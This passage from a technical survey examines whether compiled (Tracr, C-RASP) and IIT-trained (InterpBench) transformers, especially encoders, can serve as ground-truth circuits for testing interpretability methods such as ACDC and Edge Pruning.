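A distance is never negative, so f can't exceed 1, and CMD equals 1 − CPR. The two scores are therefore redundant and no longer distinguish components that help with a task from components that merely affect it, which is the distinction MIB was built to make. To restore it, an embedding benchmark would need a readout with a right and a wrong direction, such as a query's similarity to a relevant document minus its similarity to an irrelevant one.

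## Circuits compiled into weights

In a compiled model, the circuit follows from the source program, so nobody has to infer it from the weights. The best-known compiler, Tracr, takes programs written in a language called RASP. Tracr and RASP both suit encoders better than Tracr's own description suggests.

### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) as a model of how a transformer encoder computes. A RASP program takes a sequence of n tokens and returns another sequence of length n. Each intermediate value is either a sequence of length n or an n × n table of true/false values.

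The basic unit is the sequence operation, or s-op, a function that gives one value for each position. The s-op *tokens* returns the input itself, and *indices* returns the positions, counted from 0. A program builds further s-ops from these. Elementwise operations treat each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, applying tokens == "l" to "hello" gives false, false, true, true, false.

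A program needs two operations to move information between positions, and together they perform the function of an attention head. *Select* compares two s-ops, the keys and the queries, and marks every pair of positions that meets a chosen condition. The resulting table, called a selector, corresponds to an attention pattern, and each row shows which positions one position attends to. *Aggregate* then takes a third s-op and averages its values over the marked positions in each row. If the row for a position marks positions 0 and 1, and the values are 10, 20 and 30, the position receives 15, the average of 10 and 20.

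RASP also has an operation called selector_width, which counts the marks in each row of a selector. If the selector marks equal tokens, selector_width gives the number of times each token occurs in the input, so "hello" becomes 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. The count for the first *l* includes the second because RASP has no causal mask unless the programmer writes one as a condition, for example by selecting only keys whose index is no greater than the query's.

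Weiss and colleagues' software works out how many layers and heads a program needs, but it doesn't produce weights. They then trained transformers of that size from scratch on eight tasks. On seven of the eight, the best of four models exceeded 99.5% accuracy, but the models did not always learn the program. In the one trained to reverse its input, the second-layer head behaved as the program specifies, but the first-layer head attended more to the last position, where the program attends equally to all positions. On sorting, models with one layer fewer than the program requires still averaged 99.0%. These models appear to have counted how often each symbol of a small alphabet occurred and written the sorted output from the counts.

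A RASP program therefore shows how a transformer could do a task, but training a transformer on that task doesn't guarantee that it will use the same method. Weiss and colleagues came closer to ensuring this by penalising models during training when their attention patterns departed from the program's. On three of the harder tasks, these models exceeded 99% accuracy with attention patterns that looked much like the program's. But this similarity is weaker evidence that a model implements the program than weights written directly to implement it.

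### How Tracr writes the weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied the missing compiler. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x's:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx" the answer is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps.

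1. It traces the program into a graph. The nodes *tokens* and *indices* are the sources, the final s-op is the sink, and every operation in between is a node.
2. It works out which values each node can take. There are finitely many, because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed in advance.
3. It translates each node separately. Elementwise operations become MLPs, which act as lookup tables for categories and as piecewise linear approximations for numbers. Each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. The selector determines the head's query and key weights, and the aggregate determines its value and output weights.
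4. It assigns these blocks to layers, so that each comes after everything it depends on. Tracr uses heuristics here, and the model sometimes has more layers than it needs.
5. It lays out the residual stream. Every s-op gets dimensions of its own, which no other s-op uses anywhere in the network.
6. It merges blocks that share a layer and fills in the final weight matrices.

The compiled x-counting model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, and *is_x* and *frac_prevs* take one each. The program needs only one MLP followed by one attention head, but the model has two layers because Tracr's layers always apply attention before the MLP. The first head and the last MLP therefore do nothing.

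Softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights, never gives a weight of exactly zero. Tracr therefore multiplies the scores by 100, which gives the selected positions nearly equal weights and the others almost none. The weights must also add up to 1, even when a head has no positions to select. Tracr handles this case by putting a compulsory start token before every input, which the head attends to when nothing else qualifies.

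### From the program to the true edges

Each s-op has its own dimensions, so an edge is true if the sender writes to dimensions that the receiver uses. The x-counting program has five such edges:

| Edge | Reason |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings → first MLP | *is_x* compares each token with "x" |
| First MLP → second head's value | the head averages *is_x* |
| Position embeddings → second head's query | *prevs* compares positions |
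| Position embeddings → second head's key | *prevs* compares positions |
| Second head → output | *frac_prevs* is the answer |

With token and position embeddings as separate inputs, and separate query, key and value inputs for each head, the whole model has 32 edges. The other 27 are false, including every edge into or out of the idle head and the idle MLP.

The weights contain one more connection, which the list above leaves out. The head's key must also read the part of the token embedding that identifies the start token, so that the head can fall back on that token. The connection never matters in this program because every position selects at least itself. So even with a compiled model, researchers must decide whether to count an edge as true if it exists in the weights but the computation never uses it.

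### Encoders under a decoder's name

All the models in the main Tracr paper use bidirectional attention, although Lindner and colleagues say in the abstract and again in the body that Tracr produces "standard decoder-only transformer models". They explain in an appendix that RASP assumes bidirectional attention by default and that users can switch on causal attention with a flag. Taken literally, the "decoder-only" label would rule out Tracr's examples for anyone looking for an encoder with a known circuit.

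They seem to use "decoder-only" to describe the network's layout. They define such a transformer as alternating attention and MLP blocks, and their attention formula has no mask. An encoder such as BERT also fits that definition. If a decoder must have a causal mask, all the models in their main paper are encoders.

The paper's wording probably explains why people describe Tracr models as decoders. Its abstract uses that term in the first sentence, but the correction doesn't appear until the fourth appendix.

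The flag also changes what some programs compute. Weiss and colleagues' program for reversing a sequence shows this well. It first needs the length of the input. Every position averages, over all positions, an indicator that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. With n tokens the average is 1/n, and its inverse is the length. Position i then fetches the token at position length − i − 1. For "abc", the three positions compute:

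| Step | Bidirectional attention | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the indicator | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 |
| Length | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Position to fetch | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Output | c, b, a | a, a, a |

Under the mask, position i can attend to only i + 1 positions, so it computes a length of i + 1 and fetches from position (i + 1) − i − 1, which is always 0. Every position can attend to position 0, so the mask blocks none of these fetches and the model outputs "aaa". No other program would solve the problem, because the first position has to output *c*, and a causal model can't attend to *c* from there.

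Other programs depend on the mask to different degrees:

- The x-counting program gives the same answer either way, because its own condition already excludes later positions.
- Sorting and counting occurrences both fail under a mask. The smallest token, which belongs first, may come last in the input, and the first *l* in "hello" would get a count of 1.
- Lindner and colleagues also compile a program that checks whether brackets match. Without a mask, every position learns whether the whole string is balanced. With a mask, each position would judge only the string up to that point, so only the last position could be relied on for the whole string.

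The x-counting model is an encoder when compiled without a mask, but its circuit does nothing that a decoder could not do, so it is a weak test of how a discovery method handles information from tokens to the right. The reversing, sorting and occurrence-counting programs are better tests because their circuits need that information.

### How discovery methods score on compiled models

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr models, one that computes the fraction of x's in its input and one that reverses its input. In their example, the reversal model turns 0, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 0. Its first output is the last input, so the model must be an encoder. At least one of the five reference circuits in that early comparison of discovery methods therefore came from an encoder. The fraction model could be an encoder or a decoder, since its output would be the same.

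With zero ablation, ACDC recovered the compiled circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. With activations from counterfactual inputs, which Conmy and colleagues used for their main comparison, the AUROC for edges was much lower:

| Method | Fraction of x's | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 0.200 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.577 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.525 | 0.193 |

In their main text, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC scored highest on reversal, one of the compiled models, but their results table shows HISP far ahead.

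Two of the reversal scores are well below chance, even though ACDC recovered that model's circuit perfectly when patching with zeros. Conmy and colleagues join the points of the curve pessimistically, which may account for part of the drop, but the programs suggest a more basic cause. A counterfactual input of the same length has the same position embeddings as the original, so patching an edge that carries only positions replaces a value with an identical one. The output doesn't change, and ACDC deletes the edge at any positive threshold. The x-counting circuit loses two of its five edges this way.

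The reversal circuit loses far more. The length and the position to fetch from depend only on the number of tokens, so the whole branch that computes them has the same activations on both inputs. The only true edges whose values differ are those that carry the tokens through the value input of the last head to the output. Zero ablation reveals the other true edges because it removes both fixed and varying information.

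The same mismatch can occur in any model. Interchange interventions find the components that carry a difference between two inputs, while a reference circuit read off a program includes everything the computation uses. A fair test has to either vary the length in the counterfactuals or leave out of the reference circuit whatever the counterfactuals hold constant. Otherwise, a low score may reflect the choice of counterfactuals more than the quality of the method.

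The perfect scores with zero ablation are also partly due to Tracr. In a compiled model, the receiver uses nothing that a false edge carries, so setting the edge to zero has no effect. This is not true of trained models.

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues tested their own method, Edge Pruning, on the same two programs. It resembles Subnetwork Probing but learns a mask for every edge instead of every node. A penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a chosen target, and at the end the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

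Masking edges takes more computation because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs. The model has to store every earlier output and add them up separately for each component, rather than keep a single running total. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that it was hard to remove enough edges with edge masks alone, so they added a second set of masks that can switch off whole nodes.

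With zero ablation, following Conmy and colleagues, Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly from the compiled models. The reversal circuit contains two heads and three MLPs. Both ACDC and Edge Pruning have now recovered this encoder circuit, which a decoder could not run because reversal requires later tokens.

Edge Pruning required some tuning to get this result. Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to set the penalty for the reversal model too low or too high, and solved this by training for 6,000 steps, compared with 720 for the x-counting model. They also chose how aggressively to prune, and an ordinary BERT has no known circuit to check such choices against.

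Two perfect scores also can't show which method is better, and the methods differ a great deal on GPT-2 small. On IOI, with 200 examples and 96.6% of the edges removed, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on that task from 12 random starting points, the resulting circuits were about equally faithful, but any two shared only 52% to 64% of their combined edges. A trained model seems to have several ways to compute the same answer. A compiled model usually has only one, because Tracr translates each operation in the program once, so recovering its circuit doesn't test how well a method handles redundancy.

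### Exact compilation with C-RASP

Tracr's weights only approximate the program and work only up to a maximum length. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) defines a more restricted language, C-RASP, and proves that its programs compile exactly into transformers with ordinary softmax attention and layer normalisation, for inputs of any length. C-RASP programs can combine information across positions only by counting how many positions up to the current one meet a condition.

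That is enough to check whether a string of round brackets matches. At each position, the program counts the opening and closing brackets so far and marks a violation if there are more closing ones. It accepts the string if it has marked no violations and the two counts are equal at the last position.

The compiled model must compute these counts using attention, which takes averages. If positions are numbered from 1 after a start token, a head that attends equally to every token so far returns a count C at position i as C/(i + 1). Two counts at the same position are divided by the same number, so the model can still determine which is larger.

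Layer normalisation is the other obstacle, because it subtracts the mean of each position's vector and rescales the result. Yang and Chiang store every value twice, with opposite signs, so the mean is always zero and normalisation only rescales the vector. They also give a way to remove the scaling where it matters.

Yang and Chiang use "encoder" for the models compiled from C-RASP, but each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Yang and Chiang note that such an encoder performs the same computations as one step of a decoder. These models therefore do not provide a planted circuit for a bidirectional model like BERT. Tracr's "decoder-only" label is also misleading, because its models attend in both directions by default.

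Yang and Chiang also describe an earlier result by Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), who translated a logic with counting into softmax encoders. Those encoders apparently have no mask, since Yang and Chiang present masking as part of their own improvement. But the encoders have only two layers, and the logic cannot even express whether round brackets match, so any circuits compiled this way would be shallow.

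C-RASP's treatment of normalisation may be more useful for encoders than its programs are. Its models normalise after each addition to the residual stream, as the original BERT does, and they store each value together with its negative. This method doesn't depend on the mask, so it might also work in a bidirectional compiler. However, Yang and Chiang prove their results only for masked models and leave experiments on compiled C-RASP models to future work.

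Lindner and colleagues report that Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) built on Tracr to learn transformer programs by training instead of writing them by hand.

### What a compiled encoder leaves out

Lindner and colleagues advise researchers to treat tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". They mainly worry that a method could exploit the simplicity of these models. Every variable in a Tracr model has its own labelled dimensions, so someone could often work out what the model does just by looking at its activations. The weights are also sparse. In the x-counting model, the value and output weights of the working head together form a 14 × 14 matrix, and a single non-zero entry out of 196 carries *is_x* to *frac_prevs*.

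A compiled model also performs only one task. A method that searches BERT for a subject-verb agreement circuit, for example, must separate that circuit from everything else BERT does with a sentence. In a Tracr model, the method only has to exclude idle components and unused connections, so the test is weakest at detecting false positives.

The required start token is a smaller departure from real encoders, since BERT also begins every input with a special token. Other researchers observed that many of BERT's heads often attend to separator tokens, and guessed that a head does this when its usual function doesn't apply. Based on RASP programs, Weiss and colleagues suggest that real models may also use such neutral tokens for counting. If a head attends equally to the start token and w selected tokens, the start token receives 1/(1 + w) of the attention, and an MLP can recover w from that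 share.

The lack of layer normalisation in Tracr models matters more, because they cannot be used to test how a method handles the repeated rescaling in the original BERT.

Tracr models also differ from trained encoders in their outputs. A RASP program returns one definite value per position, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot model components that merely raise or lower the probability of a token, as many heads in the IOI circuit do. A programmer could write a RASP program that copies the right token into a masked position, but the compiled model would not assign relative probabilities to *key* and *keys*. Tracr also does not provide a pooled embedding. A discovery method could therefore pass every Tracr test without being tested on the outputs that encoders are mostly used for.

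A method's failure on a compiled model is also inconclusive. Lindner and colleagues point out that the method might rely on features that real models have and compiled ones lack.

They also tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They froze the compiled weights, then added and trained a single matrix that compresses the stream when a component writes to it and expands it when a component reads from it. They trained this matrix so that the compressed model would match the original's final output and the output of each layer. The x-counting model shrank from 14 dimensions to about six with almost no loss of performance. At eight dimensions, it had discarded the tokens *a*, *b* and *c*, which the task doesn't require.

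A compressed sorting model fared worse. It kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original stores each token's target position using a separate dimension for each possible position, whereas the compressed model seems to use a single number. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the compiler's annotations no longer serve as an exact ground truth for such a model. The list of heads and MLPs may well remain correct after compression, since their weights don't change. But once variables share dimensions, a component can pick up traces of values it doesn't need, so true and false edges are no longer sharply distinct.

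## Circuits trained into a model

Compiled models look little like trained ones because a compiler sets every weight. Researchers can instead choose a circuit and train an ordinary transformer to use it. Gradient descent then sets the weights, so they resemble those of other trained models, but researchers must check that training produced the intended circuit.

### Interchange intervention training

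Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The method uses a high-level model, which is a small program whose variables have known meanings, and a low-level model, which is the network to train. Before training, researchers align each variable of the program with a part of the network, such as one attention head.

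Each training step takes two inputs, a base b and a source s. The program runs on b, except that one variable takes the value it would have on s. The network also runs on b, with the aligned part patched from its run on s. Training penalises any difference between the two outputs. In the notation of Gupta and colleagues, slightly simplified, the loss is

Σ Loss( IntInv(M_H, b, s, V), IntInv(M_L, b, s, Π(V)) ), summed over pairs of inputs,

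where M_H is the program, M_L the network, V the chosen variable and Π(V) the part of the network aligned with it. IntInv stands for the output after the interchange intervention.

Suppose the program adds three numbers by first computing V = x + y and then adding z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), with V taken from the source input (4, 5, 6), it returns 9 + 3 = 12. If the aligned head holds the sum of the first two numbers, patching it also gives 12. If the head holds only x, and other parts of the network supply y and z, patching it gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and the network incurs a loss. Ordinary training would not distinguish these two networks, since both answer every unpatched input correctly.

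### BERT and multiply quantified inference

The idea behind IIT came from studies of trained models, including an encoder. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The MQNLI corpus (multiply quantified natural language inference) uses sentences with more than one quantifier. For example, "Every baker eats some bread" entails "Every tall baker eats some bread". A tree-shaped algorithm produces the right labels by comparing matching phrases, such as *baker* and *tall baker*, and combining the results step by step until it reaches the whole sentence.

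In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts (2021) tested whether a BERT model fine-tuned on MQNLI follows this tree. They aligned the tree's variables with hidden vectors in BERT, swapped those vectors between inputs, and checked whether BERT's label changed as the tree predicted. They found that BERT implemented parts of the tree's structure, while a simpler baseline model implemented none of it.

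This is good causal evidence about an encoder, but it doesn't supply a ground-truth circuit. The researchers inferred the structure from an already trained model, just as others inferred the IOI circuit from GPT-2, and the match was only partial. In the 2022 IIT paper, researchers went further and trained the structure into a model for MQNLI, one of the paper's three training tasks.

Even so, the planted version wouldn't work as a reference circuit for edges. A hidden vector in BERT combines the outputs of many earlier heads and MLPs at one position, so knowing that it holds a certain variable doesn't show which of those heads computed it. IIT also places no constraint on the rest of the network.

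### Why IIT leaks

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this problem with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Here is one way such a network could go wrong. Suppose its output is the sum of three nodes:

- A, the circuit node, computes 3x.
- B, outside the circuit, computes x.
- C, also outside the circuit, computes 2 − x.

The sum is always 3x + 2, so accuracy is perfect. With base 1 and source 5, patching A gives 15 + 1 + 1 = 17, the program's answer for 5, so the IIT loss is zero. But patching B alone gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 where the answer should be 5, so B affects the output despite being outside the circuit. If B and C are both replaced with their values on the same source, their changes cancel and the output stays correct. A faithfulness test that ablates everything outside the circuit in this way would therefore miss B's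 effect and give the circuit a perfect score.

Strict IIT (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues developed, adds a second penalty:

Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(M_L, b, s, U) ), summed over pairs of inputs,

where U is a node outside the circuit and y_b is the correct answer for the base input. Patching such a node should leave the answer unchanged. In the example, the 9 would now incur a loss. A third term, the behaviour loss, keeps the unpatched network accurate.

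The first version of Strict IIT patches one outside node at a time, so it can miss backup behaviour, in which two outside nodes stand in for each other and patching either one alone has no effect. The version used for later models selects each outside node with a probability of 50% and patches all the selected nodes together. It also sums the three losses, whereas the first version updated the weights separately for each.

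Gupta and colleagues trained the same 16 models with and without the extra penalty to see whether it matters. Patching nodes outside the circuit often changed the output in the plain IIT versions, which lack the penalty, but almost never in the strict versions. In most of the strict versions, no outside node had a measurable effect. The largest effect was in the model that computes a running fraction of x's, where patching one outside node changed the answer 9% of the time.

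In 11 of the 16 models, patching any circuit node changed the answer essentially every time. But in the model that extracts the unique tokens of a string, patching changed the answer at most 14% of the time for half of the circuit's nodes. A discovery method could miss those nodes for the same reason it misses weak components in GPT-2.

### The InterpBench collection

InterpBench contains 86 models made with Strict IIT. One performs a simplified version of IOI, and the other 85 come from RASP programs that Tracr compiled. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs after seeing a few examples, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, a collection that Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) produced with the help of language models. Gupta and colleagues compared discovery methods on 16 of the compiled tasks and added the other 69 models later. Their list of later models repeats the task of removing consecutive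 duplicates from the first 16, so the collection seems to have 84 different compiled tasks.

For each task, the compiled Tracr model serves as the high-level program, and a new transformer learns to imitate it:

1. Gupta and colleagues give the new model up to four heads per layer, where Tracr usually needs one or two. The spare heads are outside the circuit.
2. They align each Tracr head with a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each Tracr MLP with the MLP in the same layer.
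3. They train on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, usually for one to eight hours on a single GPU.
4. For the main 16 models, they continue until two measures reach 100% on validation data. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often the network and the program agree after aligned parts are patched. Strict IIA (SIIA) is how often the output stays the same after a node outside the circuit is patched.

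The later models come close to this standard. IIA and SIIA are at least 99.9% in all of them, except that SIIA is 99.6% in a model that counts how often each token occurs.

The models are tiny. According to the benchmark's published metadata, the 16 main models have between 384 and 118,400 weights in their heads and MLPs. Fifteen have two layers and one has four, and none takes an input longer than 15 tokens. The IOI model is much larger, with six layers and about 2.5 million weights.

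Training a circuit into a model isn't fully reliable. Gupta and colleagues weighted the strictness penalty from 0.4 to 10, depending on the task. When they retrained seven tasks for 20 epochs with different random seeds and penalty weights, the results for some tasks barely changed, but others varied by several percentage points on all the measures. Each planted circuit therefore needs to be checked, even when the same training method has worked before.

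The training method also limits how precise the answer key can be. Training constrains whole heads, so a head may perform its function through its query and key, through its value, or through both. Gupta and colleagues therefore count an entire head as found if a discovery method finds any of its inputs. The list of true edges has a similar weakness because it comes from the Tracr program, while training patches whole nodes and so tests individual edges only indirectly.

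The answer key for the IOI model is even coarser. The model's program keeps only a duplicate-token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover, and Gupta and colleagues aligned each of these with an entire layer of the network. The alignment therefore cannot show which of a layer's four heads performs that component's function. If MIB's planted IOI model keeps this alignment, the AUROC figures reported earlier have the same limitation.

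### Are the trained circuits realistic?

Gupta and colleagues compared Strict IIT models with "natural" ones, meaning transformers trained in the ordinary way on the same small tasks. They first compared the distribution of the first MLP's output weights in models that compute the fraction of x's. The KL divergence from the natural model was 6.87 for Tracr, 0.16 for Strict IIT and 0.12 for plain IIT.

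The second comparison tests whether the models respond to circuit discovery as natural models do. ACDC was run at many thresholds, and each model's accuracy was recorded after mean-ablating every node ACDC rejected. If two models respond alike, their accuracies should rise and fall together across the thresholds. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with natural models was 0.86 for plain IIT, 0.80 for Strict IIT and 0.57 for Tracr. Circuits in Strict IIT models were also generally harder for ACDC to recover than those in Tracr models.

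Strict IIT is much more natural than Tracr in both comparisons. Plain IIT is slightly more natural still, perhaps because the strict version adds constraints, but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences between the two versions too small to support a firm claim.

However, "realistic" has a narrow meaning here, because the natural models are also tiny transformers that each do one toy task. The tests show that Strict IIT avoids the most artificial features of compiled weights, but not whether its circuits resemble those in a language model trained on ordinary text.

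### Five discovery methods on sixteen models

Gupta and colleagues scored five methods by their AUROC for edges on the 16 main models: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, the node version of Subnetwork Probing, and a version that learns a mask for every edge. The table compares ACDC with each of the others. The effect size Â₁₂ is the probability that a randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC is higher than one from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

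| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size Â₁₂ |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beats EAP and the node version of Subnetwork Probing, though the latter is at a disadvantage in this test because it doesn't score edges separately. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG is not statistically significant.

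The result for edge-level Subnetwork Probing looks odd because ACDC is significantly better than this method but not than EAP-IG, even though the effect size is larger against EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues say they used the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated samples. With 16 scores on each side, the effect size of 0.541 against Subnetwork Probing would give a p-value of roughly 0.7.

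The published p-values fit a paired test better, which compares two methods on the same models. With 16 models, the smallest p-value a paired signed-rank test can give is 2/2¹⁶, or about 0.000031. Gupta and colleagues report this value for EAP against edge-level Subnetwork Probing, which would mean that EAP lost on all 16 models. If they used a paired test, ACDC's lead over edge-level Subnetwork Probing is consistent but small, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons. It seems safest to treat ACDC, EAP-IG and edge-level Subnetwork Probing as one leading group.

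ACDC doesn't perform best on every task. Every method except EAP did better than ACDC at deciding whether each token has an odd or even length. Gupta and colleagues did not establish why.

EAP may have done poorly partly because of how these models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until everything was 100% correct. For classification tasks, EAP used cross-entropy loss, which is nearly flat once a model is almost certain of the right answer. EAP's scores are therefore close to zero for both true and false edges. EAP-IG was designed to handle such flat spots, which probably explains why it did so much better.

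On MIB's planted IOI model, by comparison, EAP did about as well as EAP-IG. A benchmark of planted encoders trained to perfect performance could therefore understate how well EAP works on BERT.

### How many of the models are encoders

In the December 2024 version, the published metadata list only 2 of the 16 main models as having bidirectional attention. One classifies a sequence of numbers as increasing, decreasing or constant, and the other labels each token as rare, common or frequent. The other 14 models are causal, as are both versions of the IOI model.

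For many of the causal models, the direction hardly matters. Judging by their descriptions, at least seven of the 14 compute a function of each token alone, such as labelling emojis as positive or negative or alternating the capitals in a word. The task that reverses each word also seems to belong to this group, because each word is a single token and its letters stay within that token's position. Such models would give the same answers with or without a mask, so they can be used to test whether a method finds the right MLP, but not how it handles information from other positions.

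The later models include more encoders. iarcuschin, in *Add new models*, an update to the benchmark's files, shows the settings of 40 of the 68 later models that don't repeat an earlier task. Nine are bidirectional and 31 are causal. Together with the two from the main group, that makes 11 encoders with a planted circuit:

| Task | Layers | Width of residual stream | IIA (%) | SIIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
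| Trend of a number sequence | 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Label tokens by frequency | 2 | 26 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse the sequence | 4 | 56 | 99.978 | 99.996 |
| Count the letter *a* | 2 | 8 | 100 | 99.942 |
| Normalise token frequencies | 2 | 62 | 99.900 | 99.965 |
| Mirror the first half into the second | 3 | 32 | 99.979 | 99.991 |
| Swap neighbours at odd positions | 3 | 20 | 99.985 | 99.999 |
| Swap consecutive numbers | 3 | 24 | 99.918 | 99.995 |
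| Scale by the largest element | 3 | 200 | 99.907 | 100 |
| Return the last element, then zeros | 3 | 24 | 99.964 | 99.943 |
| Check that all elements are equal | 3 | 24 | 100 | 100 |

Most of these tasks, like reversal, would be impossible with a causal mask. The first number in a swapped pair has to come from the position to its right. The mirroring task copies from left to right, but the model can't locate the end of the first half without the length of the whole sequence.

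More of the models are probably bidirectional. About nine of the other 28 later tasks seem to require a position to use tokens that come after it. They include counting how many elements are larger than the current one, dividing by the length of the sequence, and inverting a sequence only if it is sorted. If all nine models are bidirectional, the total is about 20 out of 84. But a task's description doesn't establish whether its model is bidirectional. One of the main 16 models counts words by length, which sounds like it requires the whole sequence, but the metadata list the model as causal. It may keep a running count.

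InterpBench therefore already contains encoders with known circuits, trained by gradient descent. But the comparison of five methods includes only two of these encoders and pools their scores with those of 14 decoders, so its significance tests provide almost no evidence about encoders as a group. The nine later encoders weren't part of that comparison.

These encoders differ greatly from BERT in other ways. They take at most ten tokens and, like Tracr models, have no layer normalisation, no masked-word prediction and no pooled embedding.

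The reversal model also has a difficulty that comes from its compiled original. Swapping the length variable between two inputs of equal length has no effect, so the IIT loss is zero whatever the aligned node contains. Only pairs of different lengths can train the model to store the length in that node. The metadata allow inputs of 4 to 10 tokens for this model, so such pairs should occur, but a new encoder trained on fixed-length sentences would lack this constraint.

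### Effects outside the planted circuit

A circuit planted with interchange interventions should also remain valid when researchers ablate nodes in other ways. Mean-ablating any single node outside the circuit has almost no effect in any of the 16 main models, but zero-ablating at least one of these nodes changes the answer in 8 of them.

The worst case is the model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets so far, where setting a typical node outside the circuit to zero changes the output 75% of the time. The problem also affects one of the two main encoders, which labels tokens by frequency. Zeroing an outside node in that model changes up to 11% of outputs, while zeroing the weakest circuit node changes 4%, so a method that ranked nodes by this effect would put some of them in the wrong order. Interchange interventions separate the two groups perfectly in the same model,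 with an effect of 1.00 for every circuit node and at most 0.01 for any outside node. In the other main encoder, which detects trends, outside nodes have no effect even under zero ablation.

The strictness penalty makes this possible because it only requires that swapping an outside node's output for its output on another input make no difference. A node that always writes the same vector satisfies the penalty perfectly, even if later layers depend on that vector. Zero ablation then removes a vector the model needs. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside nodes with large zero-ablation effects have small outputs that vary very little. A few don't fit this explanation.

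Zero ablation helped ACDC recover the whole circuit in compiled models, but in models trained with Strict IIT it reveals constants that the reference circuit leaves out. A benchmark that mixes compiled and trained encoders would therefore need a label for each model showing which kind of ablation its reference circuit is valid for.

### One task per model

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that each InterpBench model carries out only one algorithm, whereas a language model handles many subtasks at once. They still call InterpBench a worst-case analysis because, they argue, a method that fails on these models won't succeed on the largest language models. That claim seems too strong. If EAP fails here because training flattened the gradients, it could still work on a model whose training stopped earlier. Success on InterpBench is also limited evidence that a method will work on language models,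 as is success on one-task compiled models.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) addressed this limitation in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*. A polysemantic component takes part in more than one computation. If researchers plant several circuits in the same model, a head can be part of the correct circuit for one task and a false positive for another. A discovery method then has to find what is specific to each task. The circuits that Li and Subramani extracted from ordinary decoders mostly failed to show this specificity. InterpBench also uses a single combined loss for its later models, following a suggestion from this work. A polysemantic encoder would be closer to BERT than any of the 11 models above, since BERT also has to use the same heads for many things.

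InterpBench records which components are in the circuit, and AgenticInterpBench, a dataset from 2026, adds labels for what each one does. The newer dataset covers 84 circuits and leaves out the two IOI models so that an agent can't just recite the published IOI circuit.

The dataset labels 163 components, 120 of them MLPs and 43 attention components, with one of five roles:

| Role | What the component does | Number |
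|---|---|---|
| Mapper | transforms each position separately | 72 |
| Combiner | merges two or more earlier signals | 33 |
| Aggregator | summarises selected positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Indicator | presumably marks whether a condition holds | 15 |
| Router | moves content from one position to another | 11 |

The aggregators and routers total 43, the same as the number of attention components, as expected if only attention moves information between positions. The circuits are very small, averaging 1.94 labelled components, with a maximum of ten. With 43 attention components across 84 circuits, at least 41 circuits, nearly half the collection, have none. These circuits never move information between positions, so they cannot test whether a discovery method can handle bidirectional attention.

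## Causal studies of trained encoders, and whether any gives a reference circuit

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is a flawed standard, but researchers can score any new discovery method against it. They could have a similar reference circuit for an ordinarily trained encoder if somebody analyzed one as thoroughly. It would need a list of nodes, and preferably of edges. Researchers would have to run the circuit with the rest of the model ablated, and a second group would have to confirm the result. Ideally, the algorithm would also be known independently of the study.

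The two BERT studies described earlier, Subnetwork Probing and the MQNLI work, don't give a reference circuit. More detailed causal work comes from research on search engines and proteins. This selection of studies comes from only five arXiv queries, none aimed at encoder benchmarks, so a suitable circuit or benchmark may exist elsewhere.

### Term frequency in a retrieval encoder

TAS-B is a retrieval model based on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and has six layers of 12 attention heads. It encodes the query and the document separately, then computes a relevance score from the two vectors. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) looked for the components of TAS-B that register how often a word occurs. They started from an established rule in retrieval research that, if two documents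 are equally long, the one that contains the query term more often should score higher.

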